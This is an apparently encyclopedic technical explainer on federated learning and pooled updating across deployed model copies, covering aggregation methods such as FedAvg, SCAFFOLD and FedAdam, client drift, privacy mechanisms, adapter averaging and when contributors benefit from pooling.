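# Pooled updates across deployed AI models: how instances learn as a group and how errors spread

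## What does it mean for deployed models to learn as a group?

In pooled updating, many running copies of one machine-learning model contribute what they have learned in use, a coordinator combines the contributions into a single update, and all the copies then run the updated model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists phone keyboards and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice detector among the early uses, along with proposals for hospital records, drug discovery and insurance risk. Pooling is appealing because one copy's experience can improve all the others, but one copy's mistake can also spread to them.

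### One cycle on a phone keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, uses a small neural network to suggest the next word as a person types. The network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with about 1.4 million parameters. Each phone runs one copy of the model, called an *instance*. A phone whose data feeds the shared update is a *contributor*, though in other systems the contributor may be a hospital or a company.

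The cycle starts when the phones receive a model and their owners begin typing. The app stores examples on the phone, and these need no human labelling because the word the person typed next is the right answer to the prediction problem. The phone checks in with Google's server only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, which mostly means at night. The server picks a few hundred of the available phones and sends each one the current parameters and a training program.

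The program runs the model on the stored typing and computes a *gradient*, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the model's error would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. A small step against the gradient reduces the error on this phone's data. After several steps the phone holds a slightly different network from the one it received, and the difference is its *local update*. (Training an already trained model a little further on new data is *fine-tuning*, and the phone's share of the work is fine-tuning in miniature.)

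The phone sends the update to the server, but the typed text stays on the phone. The server combines many contributions into one, a step called *aggregation*. It usually does this by *federated averaging*, which takes a mean of the locally trained parameters and normally gives more weight to contributors with more data. The result is a new *shared model*, which the server sends to the next set of phones. One pass through contributing, aggregating and redistributing is a *round*. In Google's system a round took two or three minutes, and because 6 to 10% of phones dropped out partway, the server invited 130% of the number it needed. Training the keyboard model took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users.

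Nobody types with the new model during training. Avent and colleagues stress that phones receive the intermediate versions only to train them, because one badly chosen training setting can produce a model that predicts badly. After training, engineers can measure the candidate on phones that took no part in it, then run a live A/B test in which some phones use the new model and others the old one. If the new model does well, they begin a *staged rollout*, giving the update to a small share of instances and expanding the release only while the results stay good. People then type with the new model, and their typing provides training data for the next cycle. The process therefore has a fast loop of training rounds and a slow loop of releases, and people are involved only in the slow one.

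### Words for privacy and for failure

*Secure aggregation* uses cryptography to let an engineer combine updates without seeing any individual one. Each phone adds a mask to its update, the server sums the masked updates, and the phones then reveal just enough secret material for the server to unmask the sum. In 2019 the computation required grew with the square of the number of phones, so Bonawitz and colleagues ran secure aggregation in groups of at most several hundred phones and added up the group totals. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later algorithm handles thousands of phones per round.

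A sum can still give someone away if one contribution dominates it. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor can affect what the system releases. Write $M$ for the training procedure, and $D$ and $D'$ for two datasets that differ only in one contributor's data. Then for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

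Engineers usually achieve this by clipping each update to a maximum size and adding random noise. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard language models, with $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$. Leaving $\delta$ aside, one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7 at the lowest value and about 880,000 at the highest. The second bound is a weak formal guarantee, but it describes the worst case, and actual leakage may be far smaller.

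A *trusted execution environment* is isolated hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running and hides its data from the machine's operator. Bugs and side channels (clues, such as timing, that leak from the hardware) can defeat these protections.

Four more terms describe things that go wrong. *Concept drift* is change over time in the data or in the right answers, as when a new slang word makes last year's best guess wrong. *Client drift* happens within a round. Each phone's training moves its copy of the model towards what suits its owner, and averaging those changes may not produce the model that would serve everyone best. *Behavioural drift* is gradual change in how the shared model acts over many rounds, and it can happen even when no single round looks unusual. In *poisoning*, somebody deliberately submits harmful contributions to change the shared model.

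### Where the idea came from

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term *federated learning* for its proposal to train models on phones without collecting the data stored there. Its examples of such data were the photos people take and everything they type, including passwords. A server would coordinate "a loose federation of participating devices" and receive only their updates, which it could discard after use. Earlier work had averaged separately trained models before Google's researchers did, but in data centres with at most 16 machines. Phones posed different problems because no one person's data resembles the population's, some people type far more than others, and the connections are slow and often missing.

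Avent and colleagues then widened the definition of federated learning to let organisations contribute as well as devices, so it could involve anything from two hospitals to ten billion devices. They still required the raw data to stay where it was.

Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google dropped that requirement in 2024. Phones could in practice train models of only 10 to 20 million parameters, and users could not check what the server did with their updates. Their new definition instead requires that contributors keep control over their data, which computations may use it and how anonymous the results must be, wherever the computation runs. In Google's current Gboard system, for example, phones upload encrypted training examples, and trusted execution environments in the data centre compute the gradients (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated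 data*).

In this report, federated learning means training a shared model from many contributors, under a coordinator, while each contributor keeps control of its data. This definition follows the newer, broader usage, so readers can no longer tell from the term alone what leaves the phone.

### What instances can pool

Instances can share parameter changes, records of experience, or written material. What they share determines how much a person overseeing the system can read before other instances adopt it.

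A parameter change is a long list of small numbers. Nobody can look through 1.4 million of them and see that the keyboard has picked up a new spelling or a new insult. The overseer has to apply the change and test the resulting model, and so finds only what the tests cover. An attacker with the right program may still be able to recover what a person typed from the update. McMahan and colleagues gave a simple example in their original paper. If a model has a separate input for each word, then a gradient computed from someone's messages is non-zero exactly at the words that person used. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the federated training of Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words with high accuracy, and often their order. Adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack.

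Recorded experience means the examples themselves, such as typed sentences, logs of a robot's attempts to grasp an object, or conversations with users. Instances send these records to a common store, and a training job uses them to produce new parameters. An overseer with access can search the records, remove bad ones and, after a failure, look for the examples that caused it. Designers decide whether to allow that access, and Gboard's 2026 system deliberately prevents the operator from reading the recorded experience it pools. Daly, Xiao and colleagues publish the data-processing program in a public log, so outsiders can inspect how typing is turned into a model, but the program doesn't reveal what people typed.

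Written memory and skills are text or code that one instance produces and others load when they work. Suppose an assistant discovers that a booking site rejects dates in the American format and saves a note about it. Every other instance that reads the note avoids the error, without any change to model parameters. A person can read, correct or delete the note, so this is by far the easiest material to oversee, at least while there is little of it. Ten thousand new notes a day would be too many for any team to read, and a sentence that looks harmless to a reviewer may still make a model behave badly in a situation the reviewer did not foresee.

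These can turn into one another. A developer may train next month's model on this month's notes, which turns readable text into a parameter change that nobody can read.

### Who lets the update in

Under *automatic adoption*, each instance starts using the combined result as soon as it exists. A shared notebook that every assistant consults before each task works this way unless someone adds a review step. Under *adoption after a release decision*, the combined result must pass a person's review or a fixed test before instances use it. The Gboard cycle works this way, although its training rounds run unattended. Calling such a system "continuously learning" obscures the difference that matters most for safety, which is whether a bad round only wastes computation or reaches people's phones.

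Some designs have no obvious place for the decision. In peer-to-peer learning there is no central server. Each participant trains a little, averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours and repeats. Avent and colleagues point out that such a system has no single global model during training, only many local ones that gradually converge. Somebody still has to choose the task and the algorithm, but if the participants also use their local models during training, there is no finished model for anyone to test and hold back.

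Pooled updating also differs from the ordinary way of improving a model, in which a developer gathers data from the web, publishers or hired annotators, trains a new version and releases it. In a pooled system, the deployed copies supply training data as well as receiving updates, so the model's behaviour affects what it learns next. For example, when a keyboard suggests a word, people become more likely to type it, and the system then counts their typing as evidence for the suggestion. The two approaches can overlap. A company that retrains a chatbot every few months on its users' conversations is also pooling recorded experience, but slowly and with a release decision each time.

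### Hinton's argument about digital copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist known for his work on backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients), thinks this kind of sharing gives machines a basic advantage over people. He made the case in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) and in a May 2023 lecture summarized in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

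Hinton's argument starts with the fact that digital computers of the same type can run the same program identically. Making them do so takes a lot of energy, but it lets a model outlast any machine it runs on. A brain uses little energy because it exploits the quirks of its own tissue, and an analogue computer could do the same. What such a system learns is then tied to its particular hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. It can pass on its knowledge only if a younger system imitates its outputs, which is how education works, and Hinton calls this process slow and painful. Thousands of digital copies can instead study thousands of different datasets and average the changes to their weights (his word for parameters), so that each benefits from all the data. He concludes that big digital systems can probably take in knowledge far better than brains can, and that they may before long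 be much cleverer than people.

If every copy of a model computes a gradient at the same parameters and all of them exchange gradients after every step, the group learns as a single model would. The properly weighted average of their gradients equals the gradient one model would have computed on all the data together. Communicating that often is impractical for phones, so each trains for a while before reporting, and the equivalence is no longer exact.

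Hinton's argument also depends heavily on the models being identical. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. The averaged model performed badly when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging avoids this problem by sending every participant the same model at the start of each round. Two companies' chatbots could not merge what they know this way, but they could exchange records or notes, which do not depend on matching parameters.

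In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an undated excerpt from an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits. That is 125 gigabytes, which is routine to transfer inside a data centre but would take a phone about 35 hours to upload at one megabyte per second, the upper limit McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones.

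Averaging also dilutes what a single instance learns, although MIT Sloan reports Hinton as saying that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. If one contributor in a hundred has learned something and the rest submit no change, an equal average moves the shared model only one hundredth of the way toward that contributor's version. Lessons that many instances learn together carry over well, but a correct lesson from only one may barely change the shared model.

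Hinton's examples are GPT-4 and Gemini, which he says can learn thousands of times more than any one person because their copies pool weight changes. Those copies were parallel workers in a training run, connected by fast networks, and engineers could shuffle and balance the data among them. Deployed instances receive whatever data their users give them. Pooling weight changes works in both settings, but training in a data centre is closer to what Hinton describes.

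## How are many local updates combined into one model?

At the end of a round the server holds a few hundred local updates and has to turn them into one new set of parameters. Which combination is best depends on whose errors the designers want to reduce. McMahan and colleagues count every training example equally. Suppose contributor $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, and let $F_k(w)$ be the average *loss* (the measure of error that training reduces) of a model with parameters $w$ on those examples. The aim is to find the $w$ that minimises

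$$f(w)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w).$$

Someone who types ten times as much as a neighbour therefore gets ten times the weight. Designers can choose other weights. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) weights all contributors equally in its proofs and by number of examples in its experiments.

### Federated averaging

Federated averaging replaces the old parameters with the weighted average of the locally trained copies. Adding the weighted average of the local updates to the old parameters gives the same result.

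Take one parameter of the shared model and three contributors with 100, 300 and 600 examples. Local training changes the parameter by +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 respectively, so the server computes

$$0.1(0.4)+0.3(-0.1)+0.6(0.2)=0.04-0.03+0.12=+0.13 .$$

If the parameter was 2.00 before the updates were combined, it is 2.13 in every instance that receives the new model. The smallest contributor sent the largest update, but that update adds only 0.04 to the total change. With equal weights, the change would have been about +0.17.

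The designers also choose how long each contributor trains before sending an update. If each takes a single step on all its data, the average is an exact gradient step on $f$. Longer local training gives up that exactness to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues measured the reduction on 10 million public posts from a social network, grouped by author into more than 500,000 simulated phones. With one step per round, a next-word model needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy. When each phone made a full pass over its posts in batches of eight, the model needed 35 rounds.

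Longer local training reduces the number of rounds by less when contributors hold very different data. In a test on handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues shuffled the images evenly among 100 contributors, and longer local training cut the rounds needed for 99% accuracy from 626 to 18. When they sorted the images so that most contributors had only two of the ten digits, the best setting cut the rounds from 483 to 173, and another raised them to 1,000. In a test on lines from Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a contributor, training levelled off or diverged when the contributors made very many passes over their data between averages.

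### Why a common starting point matters

It isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work. A network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, might output $b\cdot a\cdot x$ for an input $x$. If one copy has $a=b=1$ and another has $a=b=-1$, both output $x$. But their average has $a=b=0$ and outputs zero for every input.

Large networks have many more equivalent arrangements of this kind, because any two units in the same hidden layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two copies that start from different random values will usually arrange their units differently, so averaging them mixes parameters that have different functions. This is a likely reason why averaging digit networks with different starting values worked so badly in the earlier experiment. Copies that start from the same parameters have the same arrangement, and brief local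 training rarely changes it.

Federated averaging starts every round by giving all the local copies the same model. The method has no general guarantee of working, and McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging can produce an arbitrarily bad model when the loss has many separate minima, as a neural network's does. They support the method by showing that it worked on the networks they tried.

### Client drift

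Even when averaging works, it can settle on the wrong parameter values. For example, two contributors with equal amounts of data might train a model with a single parameter $w$. Contributor A's loss is $0.5w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and contributor B's is $2(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. The gradient of their sum is $w+4(w-10)$, which is zero at $w=8$. The joint optimum is nearer to B's because B's loss climbs four times as steeply.

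If each contributor takes one gradient step of size 0.1 per round, A's copy moves from $w$ to $0.9w$ and B's moves from $w$ to $0.6w+4$. Their average is $0.75w+2$, so the combined model stops changing at $w=8$, which is the value that minimizes their average loss.

Now suppose A and B each take ten steps before the server averages their copies. A's copy ends at $0.9^{10}w\approx0.349w$, and B's ends at $10-0.6^{10}(10-w)\approx0.006w+9.94$. The average is about $0.177w+4.97$, so over repeated rounds $w$ settles at about 6.04. Further rounds don't help, because at that point A's and B's changes cancel in the average.

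After one step, the size of each update still reflects how steep each contributor's loss is. After ten, B has almost reached its own optimum, so its steeper loss no longer makes its update larger. With unlimited local training, the average would be 5, halfway between the two optima. At 6.04, the average loss is 24.8 instead of 20. B's loss rises from 8 to 31.3, while A's falls from 32 to 18.2. Both contributors trained correctly on genuine data, and an engineer watching the shared model would see it converge.

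The same thing happens in larger models. Each local step uses a gradient measured a little further from the model the round began with, and the errors add up. *AMSFL* (Xu, 2025) bounds the accumulated error by a term proportional to $t(t-1)$ for $t$ local steps, so doubling a large number of steps roughly quadruples the bound. Reddi and colleagues find that the number of local steps a system can safely take depends on the ratio of variation within each contributor's data to variation between contributors. The higher the ratio, the more steps the system can take.

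Averaging more often can make the combined model worse on new data. In *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning*, Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues (2024) held the amount of data and the number of training steps fixed and varied only the number of averaging rounds. In their experiments with an image network, more frequent averaging widened the gap between loss on the training data and loss on new data, and beyond some number of rounds the loss on new data could start to rise. They also proved a bound on this gap that grows with the number of rounds, but only for a simpler type of model (a support vector machine). Frequent averaging brings the model closer to the optimum for the data the contributors already hold, which may not be the optimum for the data they will see next.

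### Two corrections

FedProx, which Tian Li and colleagues proposed in 2018, discourages each local copy from moving far from the shared model during training. It adds $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w^t\rVert^2$ to every contributor's loss, where $w$ is the local model and $w^t$ is the shared model at the start of the round. This penalty grows with the distance between the two, and a larger $\mu$ keeps the local copies closer to $w^t$.

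SCAFFOLD, which Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the direction of local training. Each contributor keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates. During local training, the contributor adds $c-c_k$ to every gradient, which replaces its own bias with the group's direction. At $w=8$ in the example, A's gradient is +8, B's is −8 and the average is zero. The corrected gradient is therefore zero for both contributors, and they stay at $w=8$ however many steps they take.

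The two methods give these results on the example. The last column is the distance remaining to the settling point after each round, so a smaller figure means faster progress.

| Local training per round | Settles at | Distance left after each round |
|---|---|---|
| One step of size 0.1 | 8.00 | 75% |
| Ten steps of size 0.1 | 6.04 | 18% |
| Ten steps of size 0.01 | 7.78 | 78% |
| Ten steps of size 0.1, FedProx with $\mu=1$ | 6.42 | 38% |
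| Ten steps of size 0.1, FedProx with $\mu=4$ | 7.14 | 65% |
| Ten steps of size 0.1, SCAFFOLD | 8.00 | 12% |

FedProx and a smaller step size both reduce the error, but they give up much of the speed that local training was meant to provide. SCAFFOLD reaches the right answer and is the fastest method. Starting from 0, its shared model moves to 9.00, then 7.88, then 8.02.

This assumes that both contributors take part in every round and that their gradient estimates are fresh. Phones rarely meet either condition. Reddi and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 342,477 users as contributors. They sampled so few users per round that hardly anyone took part twice. This left no earlier estimate to correct with, and SCAFFOLD performed almost identically to federated averaging. On their other tasks, it did no better than federated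 averaging and sometimes did worse. Reddi and colleagues suggest that the estimates had gone stale between a contributor's rounds, or that such corrections help mainly when training is already close to an optimum.

Corrections also take computing time. Xu gave seven methods the same 100 seconds on a small network-intrusion dataset with five contributors. SCAFFOLD (89.6% accuracy) and FedProx (89.5%), whose rounds took longer, finished slightly behind federated averaging (89.9%). Xu's own method scored highest at 90.2%, but differences this small on one dataset are weak evidence about which method is best in general.

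### The average as a gradient

Reddi and colleagues treat the average update $\Delta$, with its sign reversed, as if it were a gradient that the server had computed itself. The server can then feed it to any standard training rule instead of just adding $\Delta$ to the model. Reddi and colleagues call the resulting family of methods FedOpt. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) traces the idea of treating the average as a gradient to earlier work on speech recognition and on meta-learning (training a model to learn new tasks quickly).

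The simplest rule multiplies $\Delta$ by a server learning rate. Federated averaging is the case where that rate is 1, and a rate of 0.5 would have turned the earlier change of +0.13 into +0.065. A rule with *momentum* also carries over part of the previous rounds' movement, which smooths out the differences between one sample of contributors and the next. An *adaptive* rule goes further and gives each parameter its own step size. The version called FedAdam keeps two running averages for every parameter,

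$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\Delta_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\Delta_t^2,$$

and changes the parameter by $\eta\,m_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\tau)$. Here $\eta$ is the server learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how long the averages remember, and $\tau$ keeps the division from blowing up. Suppose one parameter receives a steady average update of 0.1 and another only 0.001. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\tau=0.001$, the server changes them by about 0.0099 and 0.005 per round. An update a hundred times smaller produces a change only half as large.

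This matters most for rare words. A parameter tied to a word that few people type gets an update near zero in most rounds, so plain averaging barely moves it. In Reddi and colleagues' tests on Stack Overflow posts, next-word accuracy was 19.5% with federated averaging, 23.8% with momentum added and 25.2% with FedAdam. When the task was to predict a post's tags, the share of correct tags among the top five guesses rose from 30% to 66%. On Shakespeare, where the model predicts single characters and few characters are rare, all these methods scored about 57%. An adaptive server therefore recovers some of the rare lessons that averaging dilutes, but it also amplifies rare mistakes.

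Contributors are badly placed to run adaptive rules themselves. *FDA-Opt* (2025), a paper on federated fine-tuning, points out that they often have too little data for reliable running averages and keep nothing from one round to the next. The server works from everyone's combined updates and takes part in every round, so it can keep the running averages without requiring contributors to store or send anything extra.

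*Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) presents this rescaling as a way to handle differences among contributors, complementary to FedProx. The rescaling evens out differences in scale between parameters, but it cannot remove client drift. In the two-contributor example with ten local steps, the average update is zero at 6.04, so a server rule that follows the average update has nothing to follow once it gets there. Reddi and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their proofs, where the contributors' step size has to shrink over time for training to converge, and shrinking the server's step size is not enough.

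### Updates that arrive late

In all these methods, the server waits for a group of contributors before it changes the model. It can drop the slowest ones, as Google's keyboard system does, but then people with slow phones have less influence on the result. *Asynchronous aggregation* avoids the wait by applying each update as it arrives. But a slow contributor may have trained on a model that the server has since replaced, which makes its update *stale*.

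In the two-contributor example with one step per round, suppose B downloads the model when $w=0$ and computes an update of +4. By the time B reports, the shared model has reached 8. The server gives the update its usual weight of one half, so it adds 2 and moves the model to 10, well past the joint optimum. An update that B computed from the current model would have added 0.4, and A's would have cancelled it.

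A server can discount old updates, for example by dividing each update by the number of versions it is behind plus one. If B were four versions behind, the server would divide its update by five, adding 0.4 and bringing the model to 8.4. This discount reduces the influence of slow contributors, who already have less influence because they report less often. Unless the server corrects for both effects, it minimises a different weighted sum from the one its designers specified.

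*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, leaves open whether asynchronous updates help training overall, but sees a clear advantage in waiting for a group of updates. Secure aggregation, compression and the noise that protects privacy all work on a sum or mean over many contributors. Engineers can develop each of these separately and combine it with any training rule that needs only the sum. A server that applies updates one at a time has no such sum. As a compromise, it can collect a fixed number of updates, whatever their age, and apply their average. This restores the sum, but some of the updates in it will have been computed from older versions of the model.

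### Averaging adapters for language models

A large language model has billions of parameters, too many for most contributors to train or upload. A *low-rank adapter* makes the update much smaller. The contributor keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The adapted model then uses $W+BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices), the contributor trains and sends about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

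The obvious way to aggregate adapters is to average everyone's $B$, average everyone's $A$ and multiply the results. That gives the wrong change. Shrink the matrices to single numbers and let one contributor have the pair (1, 1) and another (3, 3). Their changes are 1 and 9, with an average of 5. The averaged factors are 2 and 2, and their product is 4. For two contributors with equal weight, the error is

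$$\tfrac12(B_1A_1+B_2A_2)-\bar B\bar A=\tfrac14(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2),$$

where $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ are the averaged factors. The error is small when the two adapters have stayed close together in at least one factor, so here too a common start and short local training help. It grows when the contributors' data pull the adapters apart, which is also when client drift is worst.

One way to avoid this problem is for every contributor to use the same fixed $A$ and train only $B$. Averaging $B$ is then exact, because $\bar BA$ is the average of the products. However, this limits the range of changes the adapter can express. Contributors can recover some of that range by training $B$ in one round and $A$ in the next, and each round's average is still exact.

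The server can instead average the products themselves. The result may no longer fit in an adapter of the original size, since combining 100 adapters of rank 8 can give a change of rank up to 800. The server can send out a larger adapter, or merge the change into $W$ and start the next round with new adapters. It can also reduce the result to rank 8, but that brings back some of the error.

Privacy complicates the choice because secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the $B$ matrices and the sum of the $A$ matrices, which aren't enough to calculate the average product. To average the products, the server must either see each contributor's adapter or have everyone upload the full-sized product, giving up the adapter's small upload size. Fixing one factor or alternating between the two avoids this problem because the server needs only one sum per round.

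### How much does the choice of algorithm matter?

In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) tested how much the choice of aggregation method affects the quality of a hospital network's model. They compared seven methods for training models that used data available in the first 24 hours to predict which patients would die in hospital. They used two sets of American records. One covered 475,570 stays at a single Boston hospital, with 12 care units as contributors, and the other covered 99,987 stays at 49 hospitals.

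In the Boston hospital, the emergency department accounted for 78.7% of the stays, and death rates ranged from 0.3% to 20.3% across units. In the multi-hospital group, no hospital accounted for more than 5.5% of the stays, and death rates ranged only from 5.3% to 17.5%.

Tertulino and colleagues used every method to train the same small neural network for 50 rounds, with three passes over the local data per round. They tuned each method's settings on validation data, kept the model from its best validation round, and repeated the comparison over ten random splits of the patients. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

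| Method | AUC, 12 care units | AUC, 49 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| SCAFFOLD | 0.886 | 0.819 |
| FedAdagrad | 0.878 | 0.812 |
| FedProx | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| FedAdam | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| FedYogi | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| Federated averaging | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| FedCluster | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| One model trained on all records together | 0.888 | 0.818 |

FedAdagrad and FedYogi are adaptive server rules like FedAdam. FedCluster averages only the largest group of updates that point in a similar direction, to guard against bad contributions. SCAFFOLD had the highest AUC in every split of both datasets, but the gap between the best and worst methods was 0.019 among the care units and 0.009 among the hospitals. Across the 49 hospitals, pooling updates worked about as well as pooling the records.

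SCAFFOLD also used a different local training rule from the other methods, so Tertulino and colleagues ran federated averaging with that rule as a control. The control scored 0.878 and 0.816, which makes more than half of SCAFFOLD's lead over federated averaging attributable to its drift correction. Drift is a plausible problem in these data. The emergency department took more than 1,500 local steps per round, while the smallest unit took six by the same calculation. Federated averaging reached its best validation score among the care units around the seventh round and then steadily worsened, while SCAFFOLD kept improving until about the forty-first.

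That early peak makes the stopping point very important. If Tertulino and colleagues had reported the model from round 50 instead of the best round, federated averaging's AUC among the care units would have been 0.084 lower, a drop more than four times the gap between the best and worst methods. Among the hospitals, where scores were still rising near the end, the stopping point made almost no difference.

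Two other choices had large effects. The first was having each contributor generate synthetic examples of patients who died, a common remedy when deaths are rare. This lowered AUC by an average of 0.051 among the care units and about 0.019 among the hospitals. The second was including counts of diagnosis and procedure codes, which raised AUC by 0.038 in a separate test with a different type of model trained on the combined care-unit records. A doctor making a prediction on the first day would not get that gain, because hospitals assign those codes at discharge. Poor stopping points and synthetic patients, by contrast, make the deployed model worse.

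The title's claim is strongest for the care units. Among the hospitals, synthetic patients clearly mattered more than the method, and so did tuning, at least for SCAFFOLD. SCAFFOLD's best local learning rate for the hospitals was 100 times its best rate for the care units. On the one split where Tertulino and colleagues checked, tuning raised its AUC by 0.023 over common defaults. With default settings, a method that led by a few thousandths could easily have come last. Tertulino and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Trung Kien Dang and colleagues, which ran each method once without tuning and ranked plain averaging first and FedProx last. Differences this small make a ranking from one untuned run hard to trust.

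SCAFFOLD's success here doesn't contradict its failure on Stack Overflow, because all 12 units or all 49 hospitals took part in every round, which kept their gradient estimates up to date. When Tertulino and colleagues sampled only a fifth of the hospitals per round, SCAFFOLD's lead over federated averaging fell from 0.006 to 0.003. The study was a simulation on one machine, with small networks and no lost connections, so it is weak evidence about phones or language-model adapters. It also scored a single model shared by all participants. When each care unit trained its copy for one more pass over its own patients, all seven methods scored within 0.006 of one another.

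## Should every contributor adopt the shared model?

The shared model minimises an average of the contributors' losses, which can fall even as some contributors' losses rise. Each contributor therefore has to compare the shared model with the one it could train alone. Which model is better depends on how much data the contributor has and how much that data differs from everyone else's.

### When pooling reduces the error

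Suppose $M$ hospitals each have records for $n$ patients and want to know the average recovery time of their own patients. Recovery times have variance $s^2$ within each hospital, and the hospitals' true averages have variance $t^2$. A hospital that uses only its own records has an expected squared error of $s^2/n$.

If the hospitals average their estimates, the error from chance falls to $s^2/(Mn)$, because they now have $M$ times as many patients. But the result estimates the average across all the hospitals, and each hospital wants its own. The expected squared distance between the two is $(1-1/M)t^2$, which makes the pooled error

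$$\frac{s^2}{Mn}+\left(1-\frac1M\right)t^2 .$$

The local error minus the pooled error is $(1-1/M)(s^2/n-t^2)$, so pooling reduces the error exactly when $t^2$ is below $s^2/n$. Adding hospitals makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't change whether pooling helps or hurts.

With $s^2=10$, $n=100$ and $M=10$, the local error is 0.1. The pooled error is 0.055 if $t^2=0.05$ and 0.19 if $t^2=0.2$. By the same condition, pooling helps only when $n<s^2/t^2$, so a hospital does better alone once every hospital has more than 200 patients in the first case, or more than 50 in the second.

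These are averages over hospitals, and an individual hospital can do much worse. In the favourable case, $t^2=0.05$, a hospital whose true average differs by $d$ from the mean of the other nine has a pooled error of $0.01+0.81d^2$. This exceeds 0.1, the error it would have alone, once $d$ is above about 0.33. If the true averages follow a normal distribution, about 16% of hospitals are that far out and would do better alone, even though pooling nearly halves the average error. A hospital can't tell from its sample size whether it is one of them.

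### Leaving or forming a smaller group

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) derive this threshold in *Model-sharing Games* and model the choice as a game in which each contributor minimizes its expected error. They call an arrangement stable if no set of contributors could all do better by leaving to form their own pool. When everyone has the same amount of data, the only stable arrangement is for all contributors to share one pool below the threshold and for each to train alone above it.

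Contributors with different amounts of data can benefit from different partners. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, $s^2=10$ and $t^2=1$, so the threshold is 10 samples. Two small contributors have 5 samples each and a large one has 25. The pooled model weights each contributor by its number of samples, as federated averaging does.

| Who pools | Error of each small contributor | Error of the large contributor |
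|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| The two small contributors | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| One small contributor and the large one | 1.72 (2.00 for the one left out) | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large contributor would do slightly better alone than in a pool of all three. The small contributors would also do better without the large one, because it holds five-sevenths of the data and pulls the average towards its own mean. The large contributor would most like to pool with just one small contributor, but each small contributor would rather pool with the other small one. The stable arrangement is for the two small contributors to pool together and the large one to stay alone.

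A contributor can also mix its own estimate with the pooled one. In the hospital example with $t^2=0.2$, a mixture of two-thirds local and one-third pooled has an error of 0.07, lower than the local estimate's 0.1 and the pooled estimate's 0.19. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that some mixture always has a lower expected error than the local estimate. Finding the right weight requires an estimate of $s^2/t^2$, and their proofs cover averages and linear regression, not neural networks.

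Even with the best mixtures, small contributors sometimes prefer a pool of their own. But if each contributor can set a separate weight for every other contributor's model, everyone does best in a single pool. This requires access to the individual models, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

### How many contributors lose in practice?

In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020), Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a next-word model by federated averaging on posts from 80,000 Reddit users. They then trained a separate model for each user on that person's posts alone and compared the two on the user's most recent posts. The shared model was less accurate than the user's own model for 7,377 users, or 9.2%.

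Two common protections increased the share of users for whom the shared model was worse. With differential privacy, that share was 21.2%. When the server defended against malicious contributors by taking the median of the updates for each parameter instead of the mean, it was 52.2%. Both protections limit how far any one contributor can move the model, so they also limit what the model can learn from unusual contributors.

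The users who lost out under plain averaging tended to have small vocabularies and sentences unlike anyone else's, such as a single repeated phrase. Yu and colleagues retrained the model without them, and average accuracy barely changed. Even for the excluded users, accuracy fell only from 20.3% to 20.1%, so the original model had apparently learned little from them.

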